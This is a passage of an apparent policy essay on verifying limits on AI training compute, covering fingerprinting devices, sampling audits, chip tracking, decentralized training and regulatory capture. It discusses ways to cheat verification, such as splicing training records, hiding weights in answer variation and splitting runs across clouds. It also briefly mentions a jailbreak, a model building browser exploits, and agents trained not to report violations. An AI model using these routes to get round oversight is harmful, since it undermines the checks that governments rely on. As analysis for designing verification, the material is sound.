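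Chip security features would give the most detailed evidence, but a flaw in them might be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this expense because engineers can add them to chips already in use. However, a tap might have to handle enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Power readings are imprecise because a chip can be busy without doing much useful work. Both methods suit a rule that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

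Each side also has to trust the devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that everyone use the same simple, open-source design. The operator could keep the devices off the internet, scan them, and take a random few apart to look for spying equipment. The verifier could put the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering and inspect some of the enclosures at random.

The paper identifies no single trick that would defeat all six layers. But it notes that a cheat will attack the weakest part of the system, so six strong checks on declared data centres don't help if nobody is looking for hidden ones. The device layers all focus on specialised AI chips and would miss a model trained on thousands of consumer machines. According to the paper, such a network would probably need many accomplices, some of whom might talk.

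AI weakens that defence because a developer whose AI agents did most of the engineering could manage with far fewer people than the 287 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4 or the 1,254 Google listed for Gemini. The most dangerous cheat would probably be a small, loyal group with AI agents as engineers and unmonitored hardware. Intelligence agencies might still intercept its messages. The paper also suggests training AI agents to report violations, though the group could train its own copies not to.

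### Recording the work and repeating a sample

An auditor who repeats part of a training run needs the developer's data and weights, which a rival would love to steal. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to postpone that exposure and then contain it. Their design puts a recording device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Combined with a guarded facility of the kind that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes, it would work like this:

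1. The device computes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that passes through, and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data.
2. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, when the operator can no longer change the record.
3. The operator takes the matching data to a separate facility. The verifier supplies and guards the computers there, while the operator guards the outer room and controls what leaves it.
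4. The computers repeat the work and compare the results with the record. Ideally, only a pass or fail comes out.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only fingerprints. The device also needs random numbers, which either side could use to hide a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two.

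To let others check training, the developer would also save copies of the model at regular intervals and commit to them. The facility could then start from one copy, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the result matches the saved copy.

Suppose a developer divides the record of a run into 100,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them. Each randomly chosen segment has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one false segment is:

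1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1%

The result would be almost the same for a million segments, which is why sampling suits very large runs. In the earlier example of 50,000 chips running for 100 days, each of the 100,000 segments would take 50 chip-days. Repeating 300 of them would take 15,000 chip-days, or 0.3% of the original computation. A facility with 500 similar chips could finish in a month.

Sampling is much worse at catching rare cheating. If only 0.1% of segments were false, the same sample of 300 would catch one 26% of the time. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would raise this to 96%. A developer might also splice together genuine records of two different runs, so that only the join was false. If that made one segment in 100,000 false, a sample of 300 would find it 0.3% of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes running a test that needs little computation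 on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights, and repeating only a sample in full.

Rounding differences could make honest developers fail too. If one genuine segment in 1,000 failed to reproduce, a sample of 300 would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, so a single mismatch can't justify a penalty. The paper suggests that the verifier ask for an explanation first, investigate if necessary, and demand a temporary pause only if doubts remain. This is sensible, but it gives the verifier the discretion that decentralists want to remove. An agreement could reduce that discretion by fixing in advance how many repeat tests a suspicious segment gets and how many it must fail.

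The recording device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre. It monitors only the centre's connections to the outside, so it can't directly detect the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues concede that an operator could still hide information in the small random variations of an AI model's answers. They estimate that, in the worst case, an operator with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would close most of this gap, and some developers have begun to do so for other reasons.

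For innocent users, the main risk is the archive that the operator has to keep. If the data centre runs a chatbot, the archive includes customers' questions and the replies. The verifier sees only fingerprints unless it selects a conversation for checking, but a hacker could steal the whole archive or a court could demand it. A decentralist should therefore press for an agreement with a short storage period. The verifier might draw its sample every day and let the operator delete the rest within a week.

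Scher and Thiergart discuss a less intrusive option for data centres that only run finished models. Inspectors would restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Nobody would need to read the code or store users' conversations, though inspectors would still need access to the building. However, the restriction would also block harmless large training runs.

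### Looking for undeclared chips

The factory is the best place to stop chips from reaching undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could follow each new chip to a declared site.

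Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites and used public sources, so governments could presumably do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

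Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look much like other buildings. But a site just below that size, running its H100s at 40% utilisation, could reach the example law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. If better algorithms made it necessary to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the same site could reach it in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of verification do, because doing something dangerous takes less and less compute.

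The methods for finding these chips differ a lot in what they expose about people who have done nothing wrong.

| Method | What it can find | What it reveals about innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Production records | How many chips a factory made and who bought them | Companies' orders |
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared location | Owners' names, addresses and number of chips |
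| Electricity records | Sites with unexplained demand | When factories, farms and perhaps homes use power |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and cooling equipment | The outside of their property |
| Inspections | Chips and wiring at a suspected site | Potentially everything in the rooms that inspectors enter |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and false declarations | Whatever an informant reports, whether or not it is true |

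Production records offer the best trade-off, since they cover every new chip and reveal nothing about its use. A registry is more worrying. A government that later decided to seize chips could use it to find them, and the programmer's eight chips would be listed unless small owners were exempt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that such an exemption might be possible, but a cheat could exploit it by buying chips in many small batches. Scher and Thiergart also consider chips that report their own location, an idea that US lawmakers have taken up.

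Electricity records would be a poor way to look for small owners. At about a kilowatt per chip, the programmer's machines use roughly as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Records detailed enough to locate her would also reveal a good deal about her neighbours, and they still wouldn't show whether the power was going to chips or to a car.

These methods work better together. A developer might hide from satellites by building underwater, but few contractors can do that, and their staff could tip off a verifier. If inspectors tracked all new chips, finding hidden ones would get easier over time, because the secret stock could no longer grow. That is a reason to start with chip factories, where a verifier can learn the most while disturbing the fewest people.

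### What engineers had built by late 2026

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, but that most other methods needed years of research. In a 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

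*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors check declared sites continuously and would require any AI hardware whose use they couldn't verify well enough to be switched off. Hardliners who oppose verification technology because it makes limits possible should consider what governments would do without it. If governments became frightened enough to act without good tools, they would have to stop harmless work along with the dangerous kind. Better tools would let them allow the harmless work.

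A small group of engineers is trying to build the tools, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, an August article in TIME. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their recording device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team, with the parts costing less than the labour. They have not yet tested it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. That gap is less alarming than it sounds, because other engineers have built devices that clean up network traffic at full speed. Whether all the parts can work together against a hostile operator is still untested.

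Their design builds on a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues at Oxford for a "digital perimeter" that would commit to all of a cluster's traffic. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the Oxford study is among the broadest, with measures ranging from inspectors and cameras to chip registries and satellites. But this breadth doesn't mean that any of the measures is ready. In April 2026, according to Cankaya and colleagues, another Oxford team surveyed ways to verify that nobody had tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, and found that no single technique was good enough against a highly capable adversary.

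Security hardware already on sale also has a discouraging record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD. Funding for better hardware has been modest, with $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024. That is tiny beside the $120 billion it might cost to replace insecure chips, so governments that think they may want a limit within a few years should probably spend much more now.

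### Checks between governments and checks by the public

Most of this research is about how one government could catch another cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons directly, and each had strong reasons to report the other's violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that smaller countries could rely on a similar rivalry in AI, trusting the United States and China to watch each other.

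Rivalry between the two governments protects outsiders only while the governments disagree. They could agree to exempt their own military laboratories, or to keep the most capable models for themselves, and each could inspect the other thoroughly to confirm that it was complying. The programmer would have no say in the agreement and no way to check it. For a decentralist, this is a worse failure than occasional cheating, because better verification would make the arrangement more stable.

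Operators would have less reason to fear that an independent international body was stealing secrets for a competitor, but such a body would lack the intelligence services of a major state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

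Secrecy is also a problem. The paper notes that publishing the details of a verification system lets more people find its flaws but also helps people cheat, and it suggests keeping some methods confidential. A decentralist could accept secret locations for surprise inspections more easily than a secret device design, because a location stops being sensitive after the inspection, while a secret design could hide a flaw for years.

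Outsiders could check parts of the process without seeing anyone's data. The verifier could publish the fingerprints and choose the sample by a public lottery. Anyone could then confirm that the operator had fixed the record before the draw and that the verifier had not picked convenient segments. Independent laboratories could buy the recording devices and take them apart. The public would still have to trust the people inside the guarded facility, but several organisations from different countries could each send observers and publish a separate verdict.

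None of this would expose a laboratory that both governments had agreed to leave off the list. Outsiders would probably learn of it only from an employee, and the whistleblower programmes in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* send reports privately to the verifier. If the verifier belonged to one of the two governments, it could ignore those reports. A decentralist should therefore ask for a second channel, perhaps to a court or a legislature, that employees could use when the verifier failed to act.

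## How much a limit on large data centres would miss

Decentralists find a limit much easier to accept if it leaves home computers and small clusters alone. But people could then use those machines for work that the limit forbids in large data centres. How much this matters depends on how capable a model they could train, and how soon.

The law in the earlier example would also miss a good deal of the training inside large data centres. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on compute. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, regulators would probably have to lower the threshold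 to 10²⁵ FLOP or less, which is much closer to what volunteers can manage.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company joins several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. A law can cover this by applying its limit to the whole training run instead of to each data centre. In decentralized training, many owners contribute computers and no central party coordinates them.

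In the simplest method, every participant holds a copy of the model and trains it on different text. After each batch, they exchange their changes to the weights to keep the copies identical. This works well inside a data centre. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model like DeepSeek's V3 this way would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

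Participants can avoid most of this delay by communicating less often. Each trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change, which makes the model slightly worse. They can also send less each time. For Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, participants sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 and saved the rest to add to later messages. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, instead of 32 bits for every number in the block:

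(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The messages were therefore 146 times smaller. The computers trained for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so they spent nearly 95% of the run training.

A third approach divides the model so that each computer holds only a few of its layers. This lets people contribute consumer graphics cards that have too little memory for the whole model.

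Adding participants makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and that 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

### The largest runs so far

The table estimates compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The last column compares each run with that of xAI's Grok 4, the largest known to Epoch AI at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

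| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |

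A small team with conventional infrastructure can train a model with about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project with ten staff that plans to train on 18 trillion tokens. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so the run should take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a data-centre model from 2023. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. About 20 participants at a time trained Covenant-72B, each using at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips rather than home computers. The programmer in the earlier example has as many chips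 as one participant, though hers are older.

Pluralis-8B is closer to what many decentralists have in mind. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it in 40 days with 63% of the efficiency of a data centre. But the run used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. It could reach a fixed compute threshold much sooner. Starting from Covenant-72B's compute and growing 20-fold a year, decentralized runs would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a 21-fold increase, in one year and 10²⁶ FLOP, a 210-fold increase, in 1.8 years.

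Recent runs don't fit the trend very well. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used far less than either. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning a much larger model, but the model it produced in August had 8.6 billion parameters.

Epoch AI also considered how large such networks could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak computing power. A network with as much money invested in AI hardware as Bitcoin has in mining hardware could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but contributors would presumably expect rewards on Bitcoin's scale. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore seems out of volunteers' reach for some years, but they may be able to reach 10²⁵.

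With the August model, Teutonic-I, the difficulty would be adding up the training compute. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in which anyone could train the current best model further and submit the result. A submission became the new best if it predicted text better by a clear margin, which happened 203 times. The winning model averaged 62% on 11 tests, against 58% for Covenant-72B, which is eight times larger. The competition had no common training program or hardware, so calculating the total compute would mean collecting records from every contributor whose work survived in the final model. A law that counted each contribution separately would treat the competition as a long series of small runs.

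### Detection, shutdown and the spread of power

Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training makes dangerous projects harder to detect. Somebody could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that no single part reached the threshold. The companies would notice only if they shared information, and Kryś and colleagues found that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly.

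They also worry that a decentralized model would be hard to shut down. A government can order a data centre to stop, but a network whose members coordinate directly might have no operator to receive the order, and could carry on if some members left. No training network had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, and the large runs of 2026 still had central parts. Pluralis-8B used a single service to admit new machines, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through one company's storage. A court could probably have interrupted either run. Some developers want to remove these central parts because they make a run easier to interrupt, which is also why regulators would like to keep them.

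The paper gives decentralists good reasons to want this kind of training anyway. Models that many people own could stop a few companies from gaining too much economic and political power. People could also contribute private data without handing it to a central developer, and countries could cooperate without sending data abroad. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralized AI is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and defences develop in time, a position close to Buterin's. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt the same methods and have far more chips.

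### How much delay a cut in compute buys

Better training methods could undermine a limit even if nobody used a decentralized network. Suppose a pause cuts compute by a factor of R, and methods become g times as efficient each year, so that the same result needs 1/g as much compute. Developers are back where they started after t years, when gᵗ = R:

t = ln R ÷ ln g

If g is 3, a 90% cut (R = 10) lasts 2.1 years and a 99% cut (R = 100) lasts 4.2 years. Buterin's soft pause would make cuts of these sizes.

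Nobody knows g with any precision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling cost of running open models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match what someone else has already achieved falls. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed.

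The last column of the table applies the formula to a network that has Covenant-72B's compute, is exempt from the limit and never grows. It shows how long that network would need to match Grok 4.

| g | Estimate from | 90% cut lasts | 99% cut lasts | Exempt network matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.8 years |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
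| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60 | MIRI | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A pause might also reduce g, because some methods help much more in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Ho's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers confined to small runs would lose some of the benefit of methods they already had, and might not recognise new ones that only work at scale. The experiments used far less compute than frontier training runs, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

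Research also needs compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A pause that stopped every industrial chip would stop most of these experiments, along with the AI systems that increasingly help to run them, whereas a cap on the size of each training run would let both continue.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) doubts that scale dependence matters much. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so most of the measured improvement must come from new ideas. If he is right, g would fall mainly because of the lost experiments. The low estimate of 1.6 may be reasonable for a pause that covers all industrial chips, but it is too optimistic for a limit that lets most research continue.

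The formula also shows how large the jump could be if a pause ended suddenly, a danger Larsen and colleagues raised about a perplexity cap. If g stayed at 10 during a two-year cut of 99%, developers would have methods 100 times as efficient as before the cut when all the chips came back on.

### What a limit on training never covers

A limit on new training runs leaves existing open-weight models in circulation, and some of them are already quite dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

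Open models are also close behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes a Chinese model released in July that rivalled the leading American models on key tests. If a limit stopped the leading models from improving, anyone might be able to download a model near the limit within months. But the companies that release the best open models also train them in large data centres, so a limit that applied to everyone would hold back their next models too.

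A training limit also doesn't count the compute people use to run models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new methods can improve a finished model by using more compute while it runs. Plenty of compute is available for this, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Buterin's pause would also restrict the compute used to run models.

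Smaller developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that this copying probably reduces the compute they need several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Small copies are also much less capable than the original. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a hard science test, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Copying is partly why followers improve so quickly, but it mostly helps them reach a level that others have already reached, so a limit on the leaders would slow the followers too.

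### Whether a leaky limit is worth having

Hardliners can argue that all this makes the limit pointless. In their view, companies that obey it would stop, everyone else would catch up within a few years, and governments would use each failure to justify monitoring smaller machines. Some proposals already call for monitoring very small clusters. Epoch AI partly agrees with the hardliners, since it expects decentralized training to reduce the range of models governments can regulate through large data centres.

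Supporters reply that delay is the purpose of the limit. If an exempt network needs three years to match today's frontier, defenders have three years to prepare. Stopping the network sooner would mean monitoring home computers all over the world, even though the largest decentralized run has used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. On present numbers the supporters have the better argument, because decentralized training weakens the limit much less than open-weight models or improving methods do, and monitoring home computers would do little about either of those.

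Their argument weakens with time. If g is 10, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ within three years to keep covering the same capabilities. Covenant-72B's training run would have exceeded the lower threshold. The programmer's eight chips would need nearly a thousand years to reach the original threshold, but about a year to reach the new one. Supporters who promise to leave her alone would have to let the limit lapse around then, whether or not the defences were ready.

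## The argument that any enforceable limit will be captured

Supporters of a compute threshold promise to let it lapse before it reaches the programmer with eight chips. Hardliners doubt that anyone will keep this promise, because they expect the people running the limit to have found other uses for it by then. Their argument has four premises:

1. Enforcing a limit on AI development requires a chokepoint.
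2. Whoever controls the chokepoint gains by using it more widely than its designers intended.
3. No design can bind the people who will control it later.
4. Capture would do more harm than the limit would prevent.

The argument depends on all four. For example, somebody could be certain that a government would misuse a limit and still want one if they thought uncontrolled AI was likely to kill everyone.

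### Who makes the argument

Few published writers accept every premise of this argument. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) probably comes closest. It rejects chip tracking, hardware kill switches and coercive enforcement in general, because they would give governments unprecedented surveillance powers and invite corruption. It favours voluntary measures such as open-source safety research, bounties and public peer review. These could do a lot of good, but a developer who ignored them would face no penalty.

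*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the most detailed case. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, opposes licences and safety standards for developing models. He asks legislators to be extremely careful about such rules but doesn't exclude them for ever, so he isn't quite a hardliner. He would also accept enforceable rules on how people use AI. People who did harm with AI would be liable, and anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass a safety check first.

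The Advocates' *Can a privacy based ecosystem unlock the self governed mind* presents the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees as a champion of the "separation of mind and state". On this view, governments and corporations should not control AI because people now do some of their thinking with it. That is a good reason to protect a person's conversations with a model, but it less clearly protects a company training one on 50,000 chips. The slogan alone doesn't show that Voorhees is a hardliner.

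People who would accept a limit share much of the fear that it will be captured. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin, who once made a large donation to the Future of Life Institute, no longer wants people to assume he agrees with its politics. He thinks big campaigns to regulate AI could end in authoritarianism or a global backlash. He differs from hardliners mainly in thinking that good design can reduce the risk.

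### The chokepoints that already exist

Howard argues that a limit on compute would have to cover every chipmaker, since developers would buy from any company that sold chips without monitoring. It would also have to cover personal computers, because their owners could link them over the internet to train a large model. He quotes Yo Shavit, who studied monitoring mechanisms for chips and thought that policing citizens' computers would be ethically unacceptable.

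Howard is right about a limit that must never be evaded. A limit meant only to delay dangerous AI by a few years can leave home computers alone, but it still needs control over industrial chips or the buildings that house them. Liability avoids the need for such control by leaving enforcement to many courts and victims, but it acts only after the harm. For any limit meant to act before the harm, the premise that enforcement requires a chokepoint is basically correct.

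However, opposing limits doesn't remove chokepoints, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to deny that model and another, Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. In a demonstration the company had seen, the technique found only a few minor software flaws that were already known.

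Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no practical way to sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service. By several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. Miller (2026) confirms in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government withdrew it on 30 June, after 18 days.

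No limit on AI development was in force. The government relied on export law and on Anthropic's control over its own service. So even if hardliners defeated every proposed limit, officials could still shut down a leading model within hours.

They can reasonably reply that the order could not have switched off an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, whereas a device inside the chips in their computers could. Buterin's pause would therefore take away a protection that the programmer who gives her models away still had in June. A limit on the size of new training runs, enforced at large data centres, would add much less to governments' existing powers.

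### Capture by large companies

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. Suppose a rule change would bring three companies $100 million each and cost 300 million citizens a dollar each. The companies would spend millions lobbying for it, but hardly any citizen would give up an afternoon to stop it. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that Stigler's explanation doesn't require corrupt regulators, because the incentives favour industry.

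Its main example is the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Officials rubber-stamped inspection reports, and some of the agency's safety records were falsified. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new agencies. This was capture, but it did not make the regulator more powerful. The companies wanted weaker inspections, whereas hardliners expect whoever controls a chokepoint to use it more.

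An AI regulator captured in the same way might approve unsafe models from the companies it favours. That would do the programmer little direct harm, but it would falsely assure the public that the models were safe. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained in the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe* that supporters of regulation had hardly examined how capture might increase the danger from AI. Supporters should take this risk seriously even if they don't care about decentralization.

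Howard's concern about licensing fits the hardline premise better. A newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones, so the licensing board would decide who could compete. He thinks such a board might become the most powerful group in the world. Established companies would want the board to be lenient with them and strict with everyone else. A threshold with a published test would give them fewer chances to arrange this, although they could still lobby for an expensive test.

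A cruder version of the argument holds that the companies invented the danger to get such rules. Alexander replies that people were warning about it before they had anything to gain. Amodei was debating with other worried people how to stop superintelligence from destroying humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said publicly that developers would need to cooperate to keep AI safe. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to raise the alarm. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

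This is convincing about Amodei and the many researchers with no stake in a company, but less convincing as a claim about everyone who now wants limits. Alexander repeats a story from *The New Yorker* about Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise money and win. Brockman has since signed OpenAI's call for limits. He may well have changed his mind as AI became more capable, but his record does not show longstanding concern the way Amodei's does.

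Stigler's theory applies equally when everyone is sincere. A chief executive who fears AI will still have lawyers who prefer rules the company can easily meet. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies already gain influence over the law through tools they present as safety measures, including encryption, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques. Decentralists should be just as suspicious of zero-knowledge proofs, because a company that designs its own proof has a lot of influence over what the regulator can't see.

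### Capture by the state

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence that officials will stretch a power they already have. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department but wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) reports that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company 72 hours to agree. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

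Lee and colleagues say that the government had never applied this label to an American technology company. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government typically reserves the label for companies from adversary countries. He added that if the Pentagon disliked the model, it could choose not to buy it.

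This is roughly what hardliners predict, since officials took a power meant for foreign threats and used it against a domestic company after a disagreement. But the restrictions were Anthropic's own, and the Pentagon wanted fewer of them, so this isn't an example of a government capturing a limit on AI.

The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Decentralists, who distrust chokepoints, should also worry about a private company that could disable a system an army relies on. However, that worry is a better reason for buying from several suppliers, or running models the army controls, than for a label that also restricts contractors.

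### Gradual extension

Officials can also widen a power in small steps, each with a respectable reason. The clearest recent example began in the summer of 2026, when AI companies privately told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were improving at the mathematics behind encryption much faster than expected. The Trump administration then asked them to pause this research, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

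Anthropic has held back AI code-breaking work since October, Google's had largely stopped by November, and OpenAI has paused too, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA is now considering restrictions that go further. Industry researchers might need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and companies might have to stop customers from using AI to find weaknesses. The agency would also get the first look at any significant discovery.

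Within months, the companies went from volunteering information to pausing at the government's request, and they may soon face compulsory controls. Hardliners warn about this sequence. But there may be an innocent explanation, since the companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people use, and keeping the methods from criminals is a sensible aim. OpenAI's Altman has said the government is right to decide who sees such work. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

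One way to tell extension from adaptation is to ask whether a new power serves the original purpose. Pausing the research passes this test fairly easily. The first look is harder to defend, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and might want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), says outsiders never know whether the agency is acting to break codes or to protect them. In its favour, the NSA publicly urged people to replace older encryption, and did so sooner than the companies had expected.

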